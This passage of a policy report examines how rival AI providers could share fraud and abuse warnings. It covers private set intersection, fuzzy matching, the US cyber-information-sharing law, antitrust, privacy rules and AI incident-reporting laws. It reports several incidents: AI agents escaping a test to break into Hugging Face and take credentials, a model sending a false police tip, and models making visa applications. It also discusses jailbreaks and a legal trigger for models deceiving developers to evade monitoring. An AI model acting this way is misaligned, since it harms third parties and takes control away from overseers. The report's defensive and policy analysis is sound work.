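But the recipient can hash every possible phone number and compare the results with the codes it received. There are ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in ten seconds. Card numbers can take even less time. If the recipient knows which bank issued a 16-digit prepaid card, it knows the first six digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. That leaves a billion possibilities, which the same computer can hash in one second.

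In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues used real numbering plans to narrow the world's possible mobile numbers to about 118 billion, then hashed them all in under 150 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Most of the messaging apps they surveyed were still using hashes to protect their users' contacts.

A company could make guessing slower by repeating the hash many times. Freedom to Tinker (2014), a technology policy blog, considered 100,000 repetitions for the messaging app Wickr. That would turn ten seconds of guessing into about 12 days on one machine, but an attacker who rented a hundred machines would finish in under three hours.

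The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns companies not to call hashed data anonymous. It alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp had sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would work out the originals and learn who was seeking therapy. The codes that businesses attach to their users' requests to OpenAI could have the same weakness. If a business hashes an email address without adding anything secret, anyone who has the code can test whether a particular address produced it.

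Hashes also match only when the inputs are identical. The same phone number written with and without dashes gives two unrelated hashes, so companies have to agree on a format before comparing.

### Keyed hashes and intermediaries

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so people without the key can't test guesses. If A and B share a key, an outsider who intercepts their lists learns very little. But the key doesn't protect A and B from each other, because each can still test guesses against the other's list.

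They could instead agree on a key and send their codes to an intermediary that doesn't have it, perhaps a university, as the Conficker group did with its data. The intermediary finds the matches, and neither company sees the other's codes. But if either company gave the intermediary the key, the two of them could identify the other company's customers.

It is simpler to give the intermediary all the data. CANARIE, which runs a network for Canadian universities and other institutions, receives unencrypted connection logs from the institutions in its security programme. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports that institutions are reluctant to hand over complete logs, which contain personal data and a lot of material unrelated to any attack. The institutions have to trust CANARIE's staff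 and its security, because an intruder could take everyone's logs at once.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without using an intermediary or showing each other the rest. One common version, based on the Diffie-Hellman principle, relies on two properties of powers. Raising a number to a secret power is easy, but with very large numbers, working out which power somebody used is practically impossible. The order of two powers also doesn't matter, so raising a number to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same result as 5 and then 3.

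In an example with small numbers, both companies use a modulus of 23, which means they divide every result by 23 and keep only the remainder. Company A encodes its customers as 2 and 3, and company B encodes its as 3 and 4. A chooses the secret exponent 3 and B chooses 5.

1. A raises its customers' numbers to the power 3. It gets 8 and 4 (27 leaves a remainder of 4) and sends these to B.
2. B raises them to the power 5, which gives 16 and 12, and returns them in the same order.
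3. B also raises its own customers' numbers to the power 5 and sends A the results, 13 and 12.
4. A raises those to the power 3, which gives 12 and 3.
5. A compares the two finished lists.

| | A's customers (2 and 3) | B's customers (3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| After their own company's exponent | 8 and 4 | 13 and 12 |
| After both exponents | 16 and 12 | 12 and 3 |

Only 12 appears in both finished lists. It is the second number in A's list, so A knows that its customer 3 is also a customer of B. (It is a coincidence that B also sent a 12 in step 3, which was customer 4 with only one exponent applied.) If A sends its results back in order, B can make the same comparison.

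With a modulus of 23, either company could quickly try every possible exponent. A could also identify B's other customer from one of its own. A's customer 2 became 16, and 16 squared leaves a remainder of 3, which is B's other finished number, so B's other customer must be 4, the square of 2. Real systems prevent the first attack by using very large numbers and the second by first hashing each customer's details into an effectively random number. Google's version, which Ion, Kreuter and colleagues describe in *On Deploying Secure Computing*, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, where each value is a number of up to 78 digits and a special kind of multiplication replaces the ordinary one. The companies also mix a new random value into the hashes for each run.

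### What the method doesn't hide

Private set intersection hides what each company enters, so the other company can't check whether the entries are real suspects. A provider could enter the phone numbers of purchasing managers at a thousand hospitals and learn which of them buy from its rival. Hagen and colleagues point out that private set intersection can't stop this kind of guessing. To show the possible scale, they used one laptop and a supply of new phone numbers to check every US mobile number against Signal, and a tenth of them against WhatsApp, within a few weeks.

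Limiting the size and frequency of comparisons would help. Each side can see how long the other's list is, so two million entries from a company that bans 2,000 accounts a month would look suspicious. But a company could hide fifty guesses among 2,000 real suspects without its list looking unusual. The best protection is probably a contract that lets an auditor inspect the lists afterwards.

A match also reveals information, and how much depends on which accounts the companies enter. If both enter only banned accounts, they learn from a match that they caught the same person. This helps them work out who is responsible, but it closes no accounts because those accounts are already banned. To find active accounts, A would enter its suspects and B would enter all of its customers, and only B should see the result. B would then learn that A suspects one of B's customers. A would learn nothing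 about individuals, but it could see roughly how many customers B has unless B padded its list with random entries.

Companies that only want statistics can reveal less. In Google's system, each side shuffles the numbers before returning them, so the companies learn how many entries match but not which ones. AI providers could use this count to measure how much their lists of banned accounts overlap. But a count can still expose one person, because a company that enters a single name gets either 0 or 1, which shows whether that person is on the other company's list. Ion and colleagues describe a variant that stops when the overlap is too small.

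Google's system also assumes that both companies follow the steps, though they may study everything they receive. Ion and colleagues thought this reasonable because contracts and code audits also restrain the companies. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality*, by Miao, Patel and colleagues, describes a version that protects against a company that departs from the steps. This version costs substantially more to run, mainly because the companies have to send each other more data.

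The companies also need the same kind of data. Many businesses leave card numbers with a payment processor and keep only a token that means nothing to anyone else, so B might have no card numbers to compare. An account may also match on its phone number but not its email address. *Privacy-Preserving Randomized Controlled Trials* (2021), about studies that combine two companies' data, describes a related method that takes about twice as much computation as standard Diffie-Hellman matching. Support for people with several identifiers was still in development.

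### Matching prompts that are only similar

Exact matching finds only identical wording, so it would miss most of the parcel group's requests. Fuzzy private set intersection can compare the lists of numbers that software like Anthropic's Clio uses to represent meaning. It reports a match whenever two lists are closer than an agreed distance.

This is much harder than exact matching. If two companies each have 100,000 prompts, there are ten billion pairs to check. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains how recent methods avoid checking them all. The first phase gives nearby entries the same label, but also gives that label to some entries that aren't close. The second phase measures the distance only between entries with the same label.

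The fast methods work only if each company's own entries are far apart. In *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume the strictest version of this for long lists of numbers, and call the assumption strong. In every position of the list, the ranges of values that count as a match for each entry must not overlap. With 100,000 prompts, each would need its own slot in every position, at most a hundred-thousandth of the available range, which leaves almost no room for rewording. Abusive prompts fit this assumption especially badly because a fraudster's many versions of one request lie close together.

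Hao and colleagues also tested their method only on lists of up to 64 numbers, while software that represents the meaning of text often uses 768 or more. Their method was up to 36 times faster than earlier ones on the longer lists they tested, so this may become practical. Yang and colleagues note that other methods avoid such assumptions by compressing each entry with a special kind of hash, but often lose accuracy.

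*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes a method that needs less computation. It is designed to let separate services within one company, such as a business assistant and a consumer chatbot, warn each other about attack prompts when privacy rules keep them from sharing the text. The software removes names, account numbers and other personal details, then turns the remaining text into a list of numbers. It records only whether each number is positive, as a string of ones and zeros, and flips some of these at random. Another service can then search its own logs for similar strings.

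The random flips are a form of differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit what anyone can infer from a result. In the main tests, the software flipped about 12% of the bits. In a log of 100,000 entries, it ranked the correct reworded prompt first in 79% of searches, compared with 85% for a method without privacy protection. When it flipped about 27% of the bits, it ranked the correct prompt first in 44% of searches, in a log of 50,000 entries. The attack prompts were real, but a model wrote the reworded versions, so real attackers' rewording might be harder to match.

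Even with 12% noise, someone who guessed the exact text of a prompt could confirm the guess almost every time. In the version with 768 bits, the noise changes about 92 of them, while two random strings differ in about 384. The risk is greater for requests copied from a popular template than for long private messages, which are hard to guess. The mathematical guarantee applies to each bit separately, which is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole prompt. Gill and colleagues did not test whether anyone could reconstruct prompts from the strings. They suggest fairly light noise for sharing inside a company. Rivals would probably want more, which would remove much of the accuracy.

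### Secure hardware and noisy counts

Companies could also compare their lists in secure hardware, a protected area of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner. The processor can prove to both companies which program it is running, so they can check that the program compares the lists, reports the matches and deletes the rest. Signal uses Intel's version, SGX, to find out which of a user's contacts have the app. Because the program is ordinary software, it could compare prompts by meaning without the strict assumptions of the fuzzy methods, and should run much faster.

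However, both companies have to trust the chip's maker and its design, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from SGX. Secure hardware also doesn't prevent guessing, since the program can't distinguish an invented suspect from a real one. Ion and colleagues mention that some companies accept neither isolated computing environments nor trusted third parties.

Differential privacy is better suited to counting suspects than to finding them. *Privacy-Preserving Secure Cardinality and Frequency Estimation* (Kreuter, Mirisola and Wang, 2020) describes a way for several parties to combine their data and learn only noisy estimates. If the noise is usually within five, two providers can learn that they have banned about 400 of the same people. The noise keeps a company from looking up a customer by entering a single name, but it also prevents an investigator from learning whether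 a particular account is on both lists, which is what the investigator needs to know.

### Who already uses these methods

Hao and colleagues report that exact matching has been used successfully to find contacts in messaging apps and to warn people whose passwords have leaked. Google's system measures advertising. Google knows who saw an ad and a shop knows who bought the product, and together they learn how many people did both and how much those people spent. The table compares Google's system with the Canadian and Microsoft trials on security data.

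| System | Status | Amount of data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advertising system | In use for several years | 100,000 entries on each side | 74 seconds of computing for each run |
| Arpaci and colleagues' test on Canadian network logs | Trial | 33 institutions on average, the largest with about 144,000 addresses | 170 seconds on average, 438 at most |
| BinaryShield | Trial | 968 attack prompts, searched for among 100,000 entries | 0.38 seconds |

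The times aren't directly comparable, because Google's figure is for one core of a desktop computer and the Canadian figure is for an 80-core server. Still, none of these workloads is demanding. Google and each partner run the advertising comparison about 1,000 times a day, at an estimated cost of 84 cents.

The Canadian trial is the closest to what AI providers would need. Arpaci and colleagues used a week of logs from 54 institutions to find outside addresses that had contacted at least three of the institutions within an hour. Each institution turns an address into one point on a curve set by the address and a secret key, then sends the point to a central computer. Three points from the same curve are enough to show that they belong together, but two reveal nothing, so addresses seen at only one or two institutions stay private. The computer has to try every group of three institutions,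 which means 5,456 groups for 33 institutions but only 20 for six AI providers. With lists of the same size, that step would take about a second for the six providers.

The simpler version requires the institutions to trust that the central computer's operator won't collude with any of them. A safer version splits the key among several holders, but each institution then needs about ten times as long to prepare its data.

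AI providers couldn't copy the rule directly, because an outside address that contacts three universities in an hour is probably malicious, while a programmer with accounts at three AI companies is normal. The providers would have to compare only accounts that had already raised some suspicion. This could be useful for accounts that no single company has enough evidence to ban, since a customer whom three companies each find slightly suspicious deserves a closer look.

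No AI provider is publicly known to use private set intersection, or any of the other methods described here, to compare suspects with a rival. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three rivals share information on distillation, but neither they nor the Frontier Model Forum have mentioned matching customers privately. BinaryShield comes closest, but it is meant for services within the same company. Providers may have arrangements that they haven't announced.

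AI providers have the expertise to build such a system, since Google and Microsoft are both members of the Forum. Ion and colleagues suggest that a company should consider one when it has a strong business reason, both sides need privacy, the alternatives are too risky, an efficient method exists and nobody needs the answer immediately. AI providers arguably meet all of these conditions except the first, because catching fraudsters brings them little business benefit. The amount of data may also be too small to justify the effort. For a warning that contains two card numbers, a phone call between the two fraud teams would be quicker, if their lawyers allowed it.

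## What does the law let competing AI companies share?

Before provider A phones provider B about two prepaid card numbers, A's lawyer will want to know whether anyone could sue over the call. Congress has not passed a law specifically about warnings between AI companies, so the lawyer has to work from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, antitrust law, privacy law and A's contracts with its customers. Warnings about attacks on computer systems are the easiest to defend, and warnings about what a particular customer asked a model are the hardest.

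### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act lets companies share cyber threat indicators with each other and with the government, along with defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting an attack. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify any of these:

- attackers probing a system for weaknesses
- a "method of defeating a security control" or of exploiting a weakness
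- the weakness itself
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the remote control of hijacked machines
- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including a description of any stolen information
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it.

Two further definitions narrow this list. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the system's security or availability, or the confidentiality or integrity of its information. Congress excluded actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only violate consumer terms of service. A security control is a measure that protects a system or its information against such an effort.

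Before sharing, a company must look for and remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. In a phishing email, for example, the sender's address and the malicious link are part of the threat, but the recipients' names normally aren't. A company can comply and still pass on a bystander's details by mistake, because the duty covers only what it knows to be personal and unrelated. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) covers what companies may send to federal agencies.

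If a company follows these rules, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an antitrust exemption, and the law firm considers it critical that the Act applies "notwithstanding" other laws. But the Act doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future business plans, and it leaves companies' contracts in force.

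Some people in the field doubt that the Act protects groups of companies. A former Department of Homeland Security (DHS) official quoted in CyberScoop's *Sources* said it covers only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government. *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), from another law firm, Perkins Coie, describes an antitrust exemption for disclosures among private entities. The Act's text supports the law firms' reading, because it authorises companies to share indicators with any other non-federal organisation.

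### Five warnings a provider might send

Suppose a provider traces requests made with a customer's stolen access key to four network addresses. Using a stolen key is unauthorised access, and the addresses help identify who is doing it, so they fit the definition well. The provider would remove the victim's name and prompts, which its competitors don't need, and could then warn all those competitors.

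A jailbreak seems to fit even better, since Congress listed methods of defeating a security control, though a security control protects a system or its information. The travel agency's assistant was supposed to keep other people's bookings confidential, so a warning about the stranger's method should qualify. A filter that blocks advice on growing a dangerous bacterium protects the public instead, so it may not count as a security control. A company could argue that defeating the filter damages the system's integrity, because the model then does what its operator forbade. A cautious lawyer would reply that nobody has altered the system or taken data from it. The disagreement probably matters little in practice, because a jailbreak's text seldom contains personal data or anything about prices and customers, so few people would have grounds to sue.

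A customer's question about making a pathogen spread more easily almost certainly falls outside the Act. Asking it isn't an attack on a computer system, and the First Amendment may protect the question. A provider that sends the question and the customer's name to a rival therefore has no immunity under the Act and has to justify the disclosure under privacy law and its own terms. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement doesn't solve this, because an agreement between two companies can't waive a customer's rights.

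A cluster of distillation accounts is the most contested case. Providers can point to false identities and to resellers that gave developers access to a service not sold in their country, which looks like unauthorised access. A distiller could answer that it paid for its answers, received them through the ordinary service and broke only the terms of use. The exclusion for terms of service may not help the distiller, since it covers consumer terms and many of these accounts are under business terms. The provider would still have to show a threat to its system or the information in it, which would be much easier with evidence of stolen cards or forged identities. If it had only thousands of similar requests, its case would be weak.

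An intrusion that an agent carries out without being told to fits the definition fairly well, because Congress didn't require the attacker to be a person. OpenAI and Hugging Face could share the network addresses, the methods and a description of the credentials the agents took. It is less clear that the agents' instructions and the full log of their steps are "necessary" to describe the threat, though other developers would learn most from them. The false tip to Philadelphia's police probably wouldn't qualify, because the model used a public web form in the ordinary way.

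The Act would protect OpenAI from liability for sharing information about the break-in, but Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in itself, and a candid account sent to competitors might become evidence. The Act preserves legal privilege (the right to keep a lawyer's advice out of court) only for material a company gives the federal government, so a developer should send other companies the technical facts but not its lawyers' analysis.

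### Two lapses and an expiry date in December

Congress originally gave the Act ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | Extended |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Extended, with effect back to September 30, 2025 |
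| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Extended by a temporary spending law |

The latest extension relieved industry groups, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that, as of November 23, the Act was still due to expire on December 11.

Sharing remained legal during the lapses, but companies did it without the Act's protection. The February renewal restored that protection retroactively, but companies couldn't have counted on that in October 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. A longer lapse could reduce sharing more, since companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to act.

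Any long renewal depends on the Senate. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the bill would also add a definition of AI, and a Senate vote to begin debating its own version failed 50 to 46 in July. On November 1, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the extension. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities are among the industries asking for it.

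Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long renewal. He insists that it include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, so he will lose the chair in January. That could help the Act later, but the current Congress has little time left, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defence bill's future uncertain.

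AI companies would gain more from clearer definitions than from a long extension alone. The February 2026 extension left the definitions unchanged, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. But defining AI alone wouldn't settle whether a safety filter counts as a security control, or bring the pathogen question within the Act.

### When sharing becomes an antitrust problem

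US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. In a joint policy statement in April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, because technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. The statement gives only the agencies' view of the law, so a private company can still sue and, if it wins, recover three times its losses.

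In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions or modern technology, and told companies to consult the law itself. Two of the five FTC commissioners dissented, partly because the agencies offered no replacement. The agencies did not withdraw the 2014 statement, but it deals with cybersecurity, so companies no longer have closely relevant official guidance on sharing warnings about propaganda or biological threats.

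Old Supreme Court cases show fairly well where the limits are. In 1925, the Court allowed cement manufacturers to exchange details of their contracts with builders because they were protecting themselves against fraud. Some builders had been ordering cement for the same job from several manufacturers at once, to get more than they were entitled to at a fixed price. The parcel fraudsters similarly spread their accounts over several providers, and A's warning to B protects against fraud in much the same way.

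In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers argued that copying was unfair, but the Court held that even illegal copying would not justify a joint boycott. This case should worry AI companies that want to act together against distillation. They can tell each other which accounts seem to be copying their models, but if they agree to refuse service to a particular Chinese developer, they are doing roughly what the designers did, and their target is a competitor.

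After reading a warning, each company should decide separately whether to ban an account. If one company sends its evidence and another closes the accounts after its own review, they have decided independently, but six providers that promise to ban anyone banned by one of them have a joint agreement to refuse customers. Automatic bans would close accounts faster but increase the legal risk. Private set intersection helps a little because it keeps each company's customer list hidden, and the 2015 Act's exemption doesn't cover exchanging those lists.

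An agreement among competitors to delay a model is riskier still because it limits what customers can buy, and good intentions may not protect the companies from liability. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. A developer can delay its own model, and antitrust law allows several developers to jointly ask the government to require a delay. Common testing standards carry an intermediate risk, since they can benefit customers but can also exclude smaller rivals.

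In April 2026, the companies were reportedly sharing less about distillation because of doubts about antitrust law. Those doubts seem reasonable, since the suspected copiers are also their competitors and the 2015 Act may not cover the accounts. But a company that doesn't want to help a rival can also use antitrust law as an excuse. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, saying whether it intends to challenge a plan. In 2000, it gave one to the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, for a programme to exchange cybersecurity information. A letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, but it would probably reassure a company's lawyers.

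### Privacy laws and the customer's own data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what public communication and computing services may disclose about their users. The restrictions are stricter for the contents of messages than for account records, and the Act makes some disclosures easier to make to a rival than to the government.

| Information | To another AI company | To a US government agency |
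|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | With consent, or where necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property | The same, and also in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or under a court order or other legal demand |
| Account records, such as names and network addresses | Generally allowed | With consent, to protect the provider, in such an emergency, or under a legal demand |

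A could therefore give B the parcel group's card numbers without breaking this law. For prompts, the exception for protecting the provider's rights or property fits cases involving a stolen key and probably distillation. It fits the pathogen question poorly because the danger is to the public, not the provider. The emergency exception might let the provider alert the FBI, but it doesn't cover telling a competitor. The provider could still warn the competitor about the method without quoting the customer.

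Lawyers can disagree about whether the 1986 law applies to chatbots. One view is that a prompt is a private message that the company stores for its user. Another is that the user is writing to the company itself, and the recipient of a message may generally disclose it. The answer may also depend on whether the provider's terms let it use prompts for purposes such as training. Many providers' privacy policies say they may share data to prevent harm, which could count as consent, though a court might require something more explicit than a clause few people read. If a warning qualifies as an indicator, the 2015 Act overrides these restrictions, unless it qualifies only under the last item in the Act's definition of an indicator, which excludes information protected by other laws.

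The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to account records as well as prompts, since even a network address can be personal data. A company needs a legal basis for sharing them, most likely legitimate interests. This requires a genuine purpose, sharing that is necessary for it, and a check that the person's rights don't outweigh it. The recitals in the regulation's explanatory introduction guide courts but don't create exemptions. Recital 49 recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate, and Recital 47 treats fraud prevention similarly.

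For the stolen key, sending four network addresses would probably pass this test, but also sending the victim's conversations would not. The parcel fraud is harder because the GDPR restricts the handling of data about criminal offences unless national or EU law authorises it. A list of suspected fraudsters could therefore cause problems even if A has a good reason to share it, and national rules differ. A would also need a lawful way to transfer the data if B is outside Europe. Data about health or political opinions has extra protection, which matters for accounts that write propaganda.

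When the customer is a business, the data often isn't the provider's to share. If a software firm in Europe builds a product on A's model, A usually processes the prompts on the firm's behalf and may use them only as the firm instructs. If A sends a prompt to B without that instruction, it takes on full legal responsibility for that use and may also break its contract. The 2015 Act bars lawsuits over sharing indicators but also preserves contracts, so a provider could argue that it is protected and a customer could argue that it can sue. It would be simpler to write the permission into the contract beforehand, for example by allowing the provider to share indicators of attacks but never the text of conversations.

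### CIPAC and its replacement

Companies also want legal protection when they meet as a group with officials to discuss threats. For nearly two decades they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS created in 2006 for sectors such as energy, water and banking. A 1972 law normally requires federal advisory committees to announce their meetings and open them to the public. DHS exempted CIPAC from that law from the start, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024).

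DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025, citing a presidential order from the previous month (CISA, *CIPAC Frequently Asked Questions*, archived page). Companies lost a confidential forum, and some shared less as a result. The oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the national security think tank FDD.

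On July 1, 2026, DHS published the founding notice of a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The notice again exempts the meetings from the 1972 law, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The notice also creates councils for sectors, industries, regions and cross-sector problems. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but CISA now approves members. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years unless DHS extends it, according to The HIPAA Journal's *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

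Observers disagree about whether the replacement keeps CIPAC's legal protections. FDD says it does. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), from the water industry's sharing center, says it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says that CIPAC let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure and that the new body doesn't.

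CIPAC's formal protection seems to have been narrower than the two centers suggest. A fact sheet from CISA (2024) explains the exemption from open-meeting rules at length but doesn't mention immunity from lawsuits or antitrust claims. The public could still request CIPAC's records, though exemptions such as the one for trade secrets might apply. The power DHS used to create CIPAC lets it waive the rules for advisory committees but not antitrust law. A DHS compliance official attended every meeting, which probably discouraged improper discussions and reassured company lawyers. If executives believed CIPAC protected them more broadly, its end could still make them more cautious.

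ANCHOR-CI could be useful to AI providers because its industry councils suit companies that serve many sectors. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud and data centre companies did not fit naturally into the old structure. She now runs an organisation that promotes cooperation between sectors, so she has an interest in the new councils succeeding. She also notes that the founding notice omits many details that were in CIPAC's charter, including rules on ethics, meetings and records. A developer that joins would still need the 2015 Act's protection for any indicators it shares there with competitors, and that protection could lapse again on December 11.

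## What must AI companies report to governments, and what comes back?

The 2015 Act lets companies share warnings but doesn't require them to. A few newer laws require developers to report the most serious AI incidents to a government office, but they do much less to help other developers learn from those incidents.

### The duties in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

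- Someone gets into, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

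Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack that no human supervises.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definition but sets a much shorter deadline. Illinois's SB 315 also requires reporting, so a developer may have to check one event against three state laws.

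The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign, sets the deadlines in days. Article 73 of the Act separately requires reports to national regulators about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

These duties are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's rules require companies to report illegal content, which has little to do with an AI agent breaking into a network.

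| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four cases above | Largely the same | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
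| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What other developers receive | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | A yearly report | Nothing guaranteed |

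### The Hugging Face attack under each law

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first prominent test of these laws. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

The officials' conclusion is understandable given the wording of SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest of the law's four cases is a model deceiving its developer, since the agents reached the internet without permission. But the state would have had to find both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Someone could reasonably argue that agents that leave a test and break into another company meet that standard.

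In Europe, the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI says it connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so a first report would have been due by July 25. It's unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could have claimed the exemption, though a test that ends inside another company's systems seems to count as real-world. OpenAI may have decided that notifying was safer.

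None of the deadlines would have produced an earlier warning in this case. OpenAI announced its role publicly on July 21, two weeks before California's 15 days would have run out. The deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or decides it qualifies. Most of the delay at Anthropic came before discovery, so a 72-hour deadline would have changed little there.

Governments everywhere share little information in return. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require independent investigations of incidents or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. California's yearly summary will cover only critical safety incidents, so it will presumably leave out the Hugging Face attack.

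### What is binding in Washington

No federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the US government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyberattacks against them, but CISA was still preparing its rules in February 2026.

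President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are FTC head Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor, and Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications, the group told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

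That demand is not a rule. The task force is not a regulator, and it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15. Michael is designing a system through which developers would alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton said on October 17 that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). Its recommendations are due in February 2027.

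Developers still have good reasons to comply. The federal government buys their models, and in the summer of 2026 it placed export controls on one of Anthropic's. Clayton also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. But in October, a developer that wanted to comply had no definition of an incident and no deadline beyond "immediately".

The White House accord, which six companies signed in late September, doesn't cover reporting to the government. At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. None of the published milestones involves notifying anyone about an incident.

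### Whose liability would the government limit?

In November the administration seemed to shift from threats to incentives, but press accounts differ about who would benefit. According to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of a Bloomberg story in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, task force officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Bloomberg's source, an unnamed official, said the agencies' standards for taking action after cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

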